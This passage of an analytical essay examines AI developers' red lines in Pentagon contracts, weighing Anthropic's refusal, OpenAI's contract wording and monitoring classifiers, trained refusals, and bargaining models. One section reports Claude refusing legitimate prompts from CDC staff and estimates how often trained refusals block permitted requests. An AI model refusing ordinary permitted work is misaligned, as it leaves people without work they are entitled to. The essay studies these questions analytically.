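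The central clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic rejected. The restriction on weapons applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That policy is the Pentagon's own directive, which bans no weapon outright, so an autonomous weapon that the Pentagon approves under its own rules would not breach the clause. The original passage on surveillance ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information in line with existing legal authorities. In both passages, the Pentagon promised to follow rules that already applied to it.

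OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limits by rewriting them. This would be a real restriction, because Hegseth can change a directive whenever he likes. The published wording supports OpenAI only in part. The sentence on testing weapons cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control gives no date, so a court could read it as referring either to today's policies or to later versions.

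The terms improved after the public complained. Critics argued that the agreement still allowed mass surveillance, and Altman went back to Michael to rework it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 2 March OpenAI published two new clauses. One bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The other states the Pentagon's understanding that this ban covers deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" personal data, such as records bought from brokers.

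Amodei had complained about this gap in the law. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cites a senator's letters and a declassified intelligence report showing that the Pentagon has bought such data for years. A ban on using it to track Americans therefore goes further than existing law, and it is the clearest gain any developer is known to have made by negotiating.

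The strength of the gain depends on the meaning of a few words. American agencies that collect Americans' messages while spying on foreigners call this collection "incidental", so they could deny that it was intentional or deliberate. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, doubted that the Pentagon would regard compiling dossiers on citizens from purchased data as "surveillance". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that the NSA and its other intelligence agencies would not use the service, but neither of the two published clauses contains that exclusion.

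OpenAI's technical controls depend much less on wording. The company keeps the model on cloud servers and runs safety software around it, including classifiers that flag forbidden requests and that the company can update. Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude nor block any of it. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has more control over a running military system than Anthropic had when Michael called it a threat. Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that leaked in March. He was a rival with an obvious motive, but OpenAI has not published any record of what its software has caught.

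OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud, and such a weapon would need a model on board. But a drone with a data link can take instructions from a distant server. According to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI's technology is already part of a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, where it turns spoken commands into digital instructions. A person gives those commands, so the work does not necessarily cross OpenAI's red line, but it suggests that a model can be useful to a weapon without running on board.

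If the Pentagon breaks the terms, OpenAI's remedy is to end the contract. After what happened to Anthropic, a company would think hard before doing so.

The deal did not bring the calmer relations OpenAI had hoped for, and Hegseth signed Anthropic's designation four days later. The companies that signed in May did so for "lawful operational use", and The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that they had accepted the same terms as OpenAI. The Altoona Mirror (2026) reported that one of them said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. Without the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether the other companies secured the same gains as OpenAI.

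### The contracts The Intercept obtained

Some of the paperwork is public because journalists sued for it. With the help of a legal group, reporters obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, many of them heavily redacted, which they described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)

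All four July 2025 contracts provide for a two-way exchange. The companies brief the Pentagon on their models and on the risks they expect from the next ones, comment on its strategy for adopting AI, and run simulated scenarios with its staff. In return they may receive test data and briefings on military missions and threats. Google was also to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Company engineers and military planners therefore meet regularly and exchange information that outsiders never see. But Anthropic's contract had the same provision and the company still lost the argument over terms, so advising a military on how to use AI well evidently gives a company little say over what the military may use it for.

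The records also include OpenAI's amendment of 27 February, which allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run American operations abroad. Its "System Oversight" section might show how much OpenAI can see and stop, but the government blacked out the entire text. The Google and xAI documents have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so the difference may reflect only what the government had released.

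The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that an updated version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon describes special models for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted that version. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the final contract, then retracted this within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI maintains that the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it when the company objected. The Pentagon denies that the phrase appears in any "active" contract. The matching passage in the 27 February amendment is blacked out.

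If OpenAI's account is right, the episode is good evidence for engagement, because a supplier persuaded the Pentagon to drop a term that would have weakened the model's own safeguards. If the lawyer's first answer was right, OpenAI agreed to a model that rarely refuses, and three weeks later told the public that it would not supply models with their "guardrails off". Either way, the Pentagon asked in writing for a model that rarely refuses.

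### What the cases allow one to estimate

The replacement formula compares S, the result of supplying, with rR + (1 − r)N, the expected result of refusing. Here r is the chance that a rival steps in, R is the result if a rival supplies instead, and N is the result if nobody does.

The cases provide the most evidence about r, the chance of replacement. For general work on classified networks, r was close to 1. Each of the other three developers with July 2025 contracts agreed to serve those networks, although hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had signed a petition urging their companies to take Anthropic's position. The companies' decisions did not support Glover's hope that a conspicuous refusal might start a spiral of refusals. The chance of replacement was also high for Maven and for the American warheads in Germany, but not for a German bomb, which needed rare skills and faced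 opposition from allies. For Anthropic's two forbidden uses, r is unknown because no outsider can tell whether the Pentagon wants either use or already uses a model for it.

Any claim about how the American military would manage without the technology is still a forecast, because neither Google's refusal nor Anthropic's tested it. Google worked on Maven until its contract ended, and Claude stayed in service until its successors were ready.

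When r is high, the decision depends almost entirely on the gap between S and R. If r is 0.95, N is 0 and S is −40, refusing is better only if R is above about −42, so supplying is better if the rival's version would do even 6 per cent more harm. The evidence on this gap is mixed. OpenAI can apparently monitor its model on military systems, which Anthropic could not do, so R might be better than S. Grok's controls are unknown.

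The Pentagon had also ruled out the most attractive version of S. The replacement argument assumes that a careful developer can supply with limits, but by 27 February Anthropic could only refuse or supply without its two limits. A company that has to accept the same terms as its rivals adds only whatever extra care it takes beyond the contract. S and R are then nearly equal, so the replacement argument has little force even if replacement is certain.

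Anthropic's refusal may also have improved R. The text that OpenAI signed on 27 February did not mention purchased data, but the text it published three days later did. Between the two, there was a wave of criticism that the Anthropic dispute had made possible, and the Pentagon badly needed a new classified supplier because it had just ordered out its only one. OpenAI shared Anthropic's worries about surveillance and might have asked for the change anyway. Still, the difference between the two texts is the best available evidence that refusing can change what an army agrees to, in this case in a competitor's contract.

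Adenauer's government did something similar in 1957 when it assured the scientists that it had no plans for a bomb. A Pentagon official told Axios that OpenAI's new wording proved the quarrel "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Such assurances are easy for a government to make, but they give critics a public statement to hold it to.

These cases are too few to give a success rate for either approach, and they are also the famous ones. The news would not show a company quietly declining a project that then died, or an engineer quietly persuading an officer to add a check. The cases do count against two confident predictions, that a leading supplier can stop a military programme by walking away and that walking away will ruin the supplier. Estimating S and R properly would require knowing what OpenAI's classifiers have flagged since February and what the Pentagon did about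 it. OpenAI and the Pentagon may already have that information, and Congress could ask for it.

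## How red lines fail under pressure

A developer with a fixed red line does not have to estimate S, R or N before it refuses a forbidden use, so a customer gains nothing by giving it bad estimates. But the customer can still get the forbidden use by reading the line narrowly, using the model where the developer cannot see, or making refusal very expensive. Sometimes the developer withdraws the line without much pressure.

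### Narrow readings

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, joked that a child must have invented the tactic of advancing in steps too small to resist. A child whose parents have told him not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, which is not quite being "in" the water. Then he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. He wades a little, and soon his parents are shouting at him not to swim out of sight.

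An army could treat Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons the same way. Suppose an officer spends ten minutes on each target that a model proposes. The army cuts this to one minute, then to ten seconds. Then it puts one officer in charge of fifty drones, which strike unless the officer stops them. By the end the officer decides almost nothing, but the army can still claim that none of these weapons is fully autonomous, because a human could have prevented any of the strikes. Schwarz and Renic point out in *When AI meets the military* that Anthropic's policy does not mention the many uses that speed up or enlarge violence and "severely limit opportunities for moral restraint".

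Informed people can disagree about whether any fully autonomous weapon exists yet, so lawyers for a developer and an army can disagree about whether a particular drone is one. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, calls Anthropic's term "fully autonomous weapons" imprecise and argues that no such weapons exist yet, which would mean the ban forbids nothing an army could do today. That claim is doubtful, because the group itself describes strike systems in Ukraine that sometimes work without meaningful human oversight.

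The surveillance line has more words whose meaning can be disputed. "Surveillance" might cover only collecting information, or also analysing information that someone else collected. According to the Internet Governance Project, Anthropic tried to settle this by asking the Pentagon to prohibit the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Pentagon refused. Anthropic complained that the compromise wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

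The word "mass" is no easier to define. An agency that builds one database covering everybody is clearly conducting mass surveillance, but an agency whose analysts look up one person at a time, a million times a year, might say it ran a million separate investigations.

A red line that protects "Americans" leaves out other people living in the United States. One of Amodei's emails to the Pentagon referred to "U.S. persons", which in American surveillance law covers citizens and permanent residents but not students on visas. The Internet Governance Project mentions government plans to use AI, through Palantir, to track the locations and finances of undocumented immigrants. Those plans belong to the immigration service, not the Pentagon, but the red line would not protect the people they target.

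Reading a red line narrowly does extra damage because people stop examining uses they have classed as permitted. Amodei could say of the strike on the school in Minab that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. But the company had no reason under those policies to ask how long the officers spent on each target, which may be the more important question.

Defenders of red lines can answer that every rule has unclear edges and that a clear centre is still valuable. A live map of every citizen's movements, for example, is clearly mass surveillance. Schelling also favoured simple limits. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and later work, he observed that enemies can agree without communicating to use no poison gas, whereas an agreement to use only some gas would raise questions about how much, where and when. This supports the Google employees who wanted no warfare technology in 2018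 more than it supports Anthropic. A ban on fully autonomous weapons allows partly autonomous ones, so it is closer to an agreement to use only some gas.

A developer could reduce the problem by describing what the human must do. The contract might require a named officer to see the evidence for each target and to take at least a minute before approving it. The army would then know the exact limit and might allow barely more than a minute, so the developer would also need a second rule requiring both sides to regularly review the uses closest to the line. The Pentagon would probably dislike the second rule more than the first, because it has already complained that it could not negotiate individual cases.

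### Lines nobody can check

A carefully worded red line achieves little if nobody checks whether the customer observes it. Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov were only contractual, and the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts. It therefore depended on others to report breaches, and the raid on Venezuela shows that this can fail badly.

After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, an Anthropic executive asked one of the Pentagon's software vendors about Claude's part in the operation. Accounts of that question differ. In his March memorandum, Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use "clearly permitted" under its terms. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the appeals court described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding,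 and according to Schwarz and Renic, company insiders indicated that Anthropic had neither found nor raised any violation.

At a hearing on 30 July, Judge Lin tried to find out what the executive had asked. Parloff (2026), who followed the hearing live, reports in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* that the government lawyer said the details were not suitable for the public record. Lin wondered whether the executive might have meant only that Claude was a poor tool for the job. The lawyer said the record ruled this out. He added that the question alone had worried the contractor, and that no company executive should question how and why the military uses a product. In August Lin found that the record did not show whether the concern was about Claude's ability, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. She also noted that Michael had not identified any step Anthropic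 took to stop the use.

Nothing reported about the raid involves mass surveillance of Americans or a fully autonomous weapon, so it probably crossed neither red line. But if a customer treats questions as hostility, a developer has a strong reason to stop asking them. The red lines then stay in its contracts, and it doesn't know whether the customer is respecting them.

In a similar case, Microsoft could see slightly more of how its technology was used and had much more control over that use. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped prepare air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, with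 no exception for foreigners. A few months earlier, after protests by employees, the company had said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

After the Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a new review. Its president, Brad Smith, said that the company had relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and had not read the customer's data because of its privacy commitments. The records supported parts of the story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled a set of services to a unit of the ministry. The company kept its cybersecurity contracts with Israel.

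Microsoft's cut-off is the clearest known case of a large technology company enforcing a limit against a military customer already using its product. Microsoft could do this because the data sat in its own buildings, so it could inspect bills and switch off services. Anthropic could do neither once the Pentagon held a copy of Claude. Even so, Microsoft learned of the breach from journalists, about three years after the storage system reportedly began operating. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first story and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, so the surveillance probably continued without Microsoft.

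A promise is still useful even if the developer cannot check it. Officers and government lawyers usually take signed terms seriously, a breach leaves records, and one person who objects can take those records to a newspaper or an inspector. The Microsoft case depended on people inside the unit being willing to talk. But a developer that relies on leaks learns of breaches late, and may never learn of those in programmes whose staff keep quiet.

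The risk scores that Claude Gov recorded, which Anthropic could not read, could be the basis for a better safeguard. A cleared official, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, could review them and tell the developer only whether a pattern of forbidden use had appeared. The developer would see no secrets and have no say in any operation. Because the official would still work for the same government as the customer, this would protect better against careless units than against a defence secretary who had approved the breach.

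### Refusals trained into the model

A developer that cannot monitor how a customer uses its model could train the model to refuse forbidden work wherever it runs. One drawback is that the model may also refuse legitimate work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Internet Governance Project considers controls built into the model crude because they miss the context. It gives the example of the word "pathogen", which might trigger a safety system even though disease researchers use it every day.

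When forbidden requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate safeguard refuses will be legitimate. Suppose a military network sends a model 100,000 requests, ten of which are forbidden. If the model refuses nine of those ten and wrongly refuses one in a thousand of the others, it will make nine correct refusals and about 100 mistaken ones. Most users would conclude that the safeguard is broken.

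The two red lines are also hard for a model to apply because the request often doesn't contain the facts that determine whether a line is being crossed. A request to rank twenty vehicles by threat looks the same whether an officer will study the list or a drone will act on it at once, and a request to summarise one person's travel looks the same whether it is the only one that day or one of a million. Training might teach a model to refuse someone who describes a forbidden project openly, but it would work much less well against a project that an agency had divided among many users for ordinary administrative reasons.

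The government made the CDC episode part of its case for excluding Anthropic. According to Parloff's notes of the July hearing, its lawyer conceded that the agency had been using a commercial model, but said the military feared the same thing happening when the safety of soldiers and civilians was at stake. He argued that a buyer can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification but can't do that with a language model, and that every new version gives the supplier another chance to add a guardrail without mentioning it. Lin asked whether this was so different from drones, since a supplier could also hide something in the software of each new shipment. She later found no evidence that the CDC had thought the refusals malicious or even careless, or that it was dissatisfied with Anthropic's solution.

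Two of the three appeals judges took the government's worry more seriously. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". At the same argument in May, a promise about the current version did not reassure Judge Gregory Katsas. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported him saying that it hardly mattered which version the court considered, because AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today".

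The majority in the September ruling read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover openly announced refusals, not just hidden guardrails. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes Judge Henderson's objection that under that reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce its restrictions would pose "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating" the product.

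Henderson's phrase "willing and able" describes the developer's difficulty. A developer that keeps a red line only in the contract cannot enforce it. Training the line into the model lets the developer enforce it to some extent, but the Pentagon may treat that ability as a security threat. Anthropic had relied mostly on the contract for its two red lines, and the Pentagon excluded the company anyway.

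Developers can best answer the fear of hidden guardrails by making trained refusals as visible as possible. A developer can give the customer a list of what the model will decline, have the model say openly when it is declining, and let the customer test every version before using it, as the Pentagon already did with Claude. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, argued at the hearing that a real saboteur would promise anything and then do the damage, and would never take a public stand on usage restrictions. His argument is persuasive about motives, but motives do not matter under the majority's reading. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's complaint that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Even a full list of refusals would not change the developer's legal position.

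### Punishing a firm that will not yield

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that a person can gain in bargaining by being visibly unable to give way, and that "to burn bridges behind one may suffice to undo an opponent". An army that has destroyed its only line of retreat will fight, and an enemy who sees this may decide not to attack. A red line can work the same way, since a customer who knows the developer will never drop it sees no point in threatening the developer.

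This reasoning leaves out everyone else who is watching. Let q be the chance that the developer yields, G the customer's gain if it does, D the effect of a punishment on other suppliers, and c what the punishment costs the customer. If the customer makes a threat and always carries it out, it can expect

qG + (1 − q)(D − c)

Suppose the developer has made it impossible for itself to back down, so q is 0 and the customer's result from punishing it is D − c. Suppose also that c, the customer's loss from punishing, is 3 in invented units. If punishment does little to bring other suppliers into line, so that D is 1, the customer ends up 2 worse off and should leave the developer alone. If D is 5, the customer ends up 2 better off, even though everyone knows the developer will not change its position. Firmness therefore protects the developer only when the customer would gain less from intimidating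 other suppliers than it would lose by punishing.

A developer that is nearly firm does worse than one that is completely firm. Suppose G is 10, with D still 1 and c still 3. The customer then expects to gain from the threat whenever q, the chance that the developer yields, is above one in six. It expects to lose 0.8 if q is one in ten and to gain 0.4 if q is one in five. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions for the Pentagon and, as Schwarz and Renic note, loosened its policy on catastrophic risks the same day Hegseth set his deadline. An official who had seen both concessions could reasonably have put the chance of a third well above one in six.

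Lin's August finding that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic implies that D mattered to them. She also thought the record plausibly supported the view that the government would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing the company. That fits the formula, since a customer can gain D from the audience and still hope for G.

The measures against Anthropic also affected organizations outside the military. Within days, the Treasury, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency had stopped using Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures affected them, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or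 process, and 38 employees of AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate.

It is harder to say how much the Pentagon gained from this fear. Eight companies had agreed to its terms for classified networks by May, but OpenAI, Google and xAI had loosened their safeguards for unclassified systems before the punishment, so those three might have signed anyway. Fear can also drive suppliers away, and CCIA argues that the appeals ruling makes working with the Pentagon riskier for commercial firms. If the best of them stayed out, D could be negative.

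The appeals judges described the exclusion differently. According to their opinion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Hegseth avoided a risk "by making a clean break" and so spared the Pentagon a slow inquiry into how each contractor used Claude. On this account, excluding Anthropic was useful in itself, which makes c small or even negative, and a customer in that position will punish a developer that holds firm whether or not anyone is watching. The two courts disagreed about motive, but on either account, holding firm would not have saved Anthropic.

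Schelling also thought that a threat must come with an assurance. A robber who says "stop or I'll shoot" has to convince his victim that he won't shoot someone who stops. In a court filing about the designation, the government described a risk that Anthropic would secretly alter its model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have saved the company. The government filed it months later for a legal purpose, so it is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done that evening. But if other developers believe Lin's reading, they have less reason to yield to the next threat.

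Someone who regards a red line as a side constraint, in Nozick's sense, can say that nothing failed here. Anthropic promised not to help with two uses and did not agree to help with them, and being punished for keeping a promise doesn't mean the promise failed. This is a good reply for a company that can survive the punishment. A company that goes bankrupt also keeps its promise, but its customers and engineers go elsewhere, where its red line no longer applies.

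Courts and developers can help a red line last by raising c, the customer's loss from punishing a developer. If c rises from 3 to 6, the customer no longer gains by making an example of a developer, even when D is 5. Lin's order raised c by striking down the boycott, but the appeals ruling lowered it again for exclusions under the 2018 law. Developers can raise c by holding the same line, since a customer that punishes its only four suppliers has nobody left to buy from. On 27 February Altman said publicly that he shared Anthropic's red lines, but OpenAI signed with the Pentagon that night. If OpenAI had instead refused any terms that Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would have faced something close to this situation. Rivals that openly agree on their terms of sale may break competition law, so each would have to hold the line without being sure that the others would.

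### Pledges the developer withdraws

OpenAI and Google each gave up a red line without a public ultimatum from any government. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited both weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. On 10 January, the company published a rewritten policy without the phrase "military and warfare". It did not announce the change, which The Intercept reported two days later. The new policy still prohibited users from harming others, for example by developing or using weapons.

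A spokesperson first said that OpenAI wanted universal principles that would be easy to remember and apply. The company then added that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old ban allowed this. At Davos the same month, Anna Makanju, its vice-president for global affairs, said that many people had read the "blanket prohibition" as excluding uses OpenAI wanted to support, such as work on preventing suicide among veterans.

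The explanation is partly convincing. A ban on everything military also prohibits harmless and helpful work, and a company that finds its rule too broad should narrow it. But OpenAI could have kept the ban and added exceptions for cybersecurity and health. Deleting the phrase removed the presumption against military work, so someone then had to show why a particular military use was harmful. Twenty-five months later, OpenAI accepted a contract for "all lawful purposes" with three narrower red lines.

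Google dropped its red lines more openly and gave a more ambitious reason. In June 2018, after the protest over Project Maven, Sundar Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, for other technology mainly meant to injure people, and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that, among other things, supports national security.

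Google replaced the list with promises of human oversight, respect for international law, and AI whose likely benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks. This replaced a red line with a judgment about outcomes. Manyika and Hassabis could defend the change as a response to new facts, since AI was much more powerful in 2025 than in 2018. But the competition between countries was less new. In July 2017, almost a year before Google made its pledge, China had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The value of military contracts had clearly changed, and so had the influence of the employees who had demanded the pledge. In April 2024 Google had fired dozens of workers after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

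Neither company had a way to commit itself in Schelling's sense, by making it hard to back down. A pledge on a website is easy to remove, and the people most likely to object are employees, who can lose their jobs, and members of the public, who mostly do not read usage policies. Contracts are harder to change because the customer has to agree, but a military customer will readily agree to remove a limit on itself.

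A developer could make its red lines harder to drop by writing into its charter that none can lapse until a year after it publicly announces the change and its reasons. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have corrected an overbroad ban and Google could still have changed its mind about national security, but employees, customers and legislators would have had time to respond. The delay would also help against ultimatums like Hegseth's, which gave Anthropic three days. A company legally required to wait a year cannot give way that quickly, so q is close to 0 at the deadline.

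The delay has two drawbacks. It will not deter a customer that punishes the developer to influence those watching, since D − c does not depend on whether this developer could have yielded. It also prevents the developer from making an exception in a real emergency, when most defenders of red lines think it should. The charter could let an outside arbitrator approve an exception within hours, but the customer would then have to persuade the arbitrator that an emergency existed, probably with classified evidence that the developer could not examine.

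## How outcome-weighing fails under pressure

A developer that weighs outcomes depends on secret evidence for almost every military request, because it has to estimate what each use will do and the customer holds most of the facts. If it instead kept a red line and let an arbitrator grant emergency exceptions, it would depend on such evidence only in emergencies. The customer can also ask for a little at a time, point to a rival that would agree, or declare an emergency, and the developer has financial reasons to be persuaded.

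### What the customer knows

Most of the results that matter come after the developer hands over the model. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and The Intercept had to sue to obtain even redacted contracts. Developers may also stop trying to judge particular operations. Techdirt quotes a transcript of an OpenAI staff meeting in March 2026 at which Sam Altman said that employees might approve of the strikes on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." A developer that accepts this can still estimate the results of supplying the military in general, but it has to leave out whether a particular war is worth fighting, which may matter more than everything the estimate includes.

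The military also chooses which facts to share with the developer. Suppose a developer thinks a new use is equally likely to do good or harm overall, and the military then briefs it on an operation in which the model saved lives. If the use does good, the chance that the military could give such a briefing might be 90 per cent. If it does harm, the military could probably still find one success to describe, so the chance might be 60 per cent. The developer should then raise its estimate that the use does good from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent. A developer that forgets that the military chose the example will raise it much further.

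By the same reasoning, the developer should lower its estimate to 20 per cent if no briefing comes. But this works only if a military would normally share good news, and armies also keep successes secret, for example to protect a spy.

A defender of outcome-weighing can reply that the developer has information the customer lacks. It can measure how often its model invents facts or misreads an image, and it doesn't need a security clearance to do so. Dario Amodei relied on this kind of knowledge when he described in emails to the Pentagon how Claude behaves in unusual cases. Weighing outcomes is therefore more trustworthy when the result depends mainly on the model than when it depends on what commanders do with it.

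The developer can also put the burden of proof on the customer and refuse any dangerous use whose benefits the customer will not document. This policy would lead it to refuse some good uses whose benefits really are secret. The developer would also be following a general prohibition with exceptions, which departs from judging each use by its likely results.

### One concession at a time

Suppose a developer estimates that quitting a military contract would do 8 units of harm, because a less careful rival would take over. The customer asks the developer to drop one restriction, which would do 5 units of harm. The developer agrees, since 5 is less than 8. A few months later the customer asks for another concession of the same size. Quitting now would not undo the first concession, so the developer compares 5 with 8 again and agrees.

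| Request | Total harm if the developer concedes | Total harm if it quits at this point |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 8 |
| Second | 10 | 13 |
| Third | 15 | 18 |
| Fourth | 20 | 23 |

Conceding looks 3 units better than quitting each time. Yet the four concessions together do 20 units of harm, while quitting at the first request would have done 8. A customer who knew the developer's figures could get even more by asking each time for something that does 7 units of harm. The developer would still agree to all four requests, and the total harm would be 28.

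Comparing a single concession with quitting is a mistake when the first concession makes others likely. Suppose conceding once causes a loss of 5 and quitting causes a loss of 8. A developer that concedes now and quits if the customer asks again has an expected loss of 5 + 8p, where p is the chance of a second request. This is less than 8 only if p is below three eighths. If p is three quarters, the expected loss is 11, so the developer should quit at once.

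The emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, allow a partial test of this pattern. They run from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew on them in its August ruling. The Pentagon asked Anthropic in the autumn to remove every restriction at once, and in his January memorandum Hegseth told the whole industry to expect the same demand. Anthropic moved gradually, agreeing to drop most of its restrictions. The court's account of the talks does not list the dropped restrictions or give their order, so readers cannot tell from it whether each one looked minor when Anthropic gave it up.

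After that the two sides argued over wording. On 15 February, in an email published in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei told Michael that some of Anthropic's intent might have been "lost in the back and forth on legal language". Eleven days later he rejected what officials called their final offer. Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026) quotes him saying the text, which had arrived overnight, made "virtually no progress" on the two remaining limits.

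The exchange continued even after the supply-chain-risk designation. On 4 March Michael sent updated contract language and wrote that he hoped it would work "as I am running out of time". Amodei then said publicly that the two sides had been discussing ways to serve the Pentagon that would "adhere to our two narrow exceptions". According to Fortune (2026), Michael replied on X that there was no active negotiation.

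Anthropic's behaviour partly fits the example. It conceded repeatedly and then stopped, although quitting would by then have hurt it far more than when the talks began. It may have weighed only the restrictions it dropped and treated the last two as fixed, or it may have weighed all of them and judged that giving up either of the last two would do more harm than leaving. The emails don't settle which is right, because Anthropic would have refused in either case. In them, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it wanted another vendor. A developer that has already thought about leaving is less likely to assume it must accommodate each new demand.

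Small concessions are not always a mistake. Some of the restrictions Anthropic dropped may have been too broad, as OpenAI's old ban on all military use arguably was. A company that quit at the first request for fear of a second would lose contracts worth keeping. The decision should depend on the evidence that more requests will follow, and here that evidence was unusually good. Hegseth's memorandum had made the final aim public, so Anthropic could expect further requests until it had no restrictions left. It could therefore weigh all the concessions together against what it would lose by leaving.

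### Mice, vaccines and the replacement excuse

The replacement argument can be sound, since a rival sometimes will take the work. But people can also use it as an excuse for something they wanted to do anyway, and economists have studied how readily they do so.

In the best-known experiment, Falk and Szech offered participants in Bonn money to let a laboratory mouse die (*Morals and Markets*, 2013). The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, and the experimenters bought and cared for the survivors. When participants chose alone between €10 and the mouse, 45.9 per cent took the money. In a second version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Here 72.2 per cent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a third version, with seven buyers and nine sellers, the share rose to about 76 per cent. The average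 price of a mouse's life also fell from around €10 to €5.10, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013). Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that shoppers normally choose at a fixed price, so the participants who decided alone were the ones in a real market. They also counted dead mice instead of willing sellers, and found that almost the same share died when participants decided alone (45.9 per cent) as when they bargained in pairs (47.7 per cent). Falk and Szech (2015), in *Institutions and morals*, answered that 70 per cent of the mice at risk in the larger market died.

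A more damaging objection concerns repetition. Participants who decided alone did so once, while those in the markets traded for ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of repetition from that of the market. Their participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would cancel a 60-franc donation that paid for surgery on a leprosy patient in India. In a single round, 41.2 per cent of those outside a market and 41.8 per cent of those in one were willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less. Over ten rounds the shares were 69.4 and 74.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Repetition had made people more willing to cancel the donation, and the market had added little or nothing.

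Participants did not become steadily more selfish, but about 60 per cent of those who decided alone over ten rounds changed their price at least once. Judged by their least generous round, nearly 90 per cent of these people would cancel the donation for 10 francs or less, compared with 42 per cent judged by their most generous round. Similarly, a customer that can ask a developer ten times, and keep whatever it gets, needs the developer to give in only once. The comparison is imperfect because only one randomly chosen round counted in the experiment, so a participant who gave in once risked less than a company that signs away a restriction.

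Unlike the work above, a 2020 paper by Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech isolates the effect of thinking that someone else will do it. It studies what economists call being pivotal, meaning that one's own choice settles the outcome. The researchers put participants in groups of eight with eight mice, and all the mice died if even one member took the money. Anyone who expected another member to take it could think that refusing would save no mice. More people agreed to the killing than when each decided alone about one mouse, and their beliefs about whether their own choice would matter largely explained the increase.

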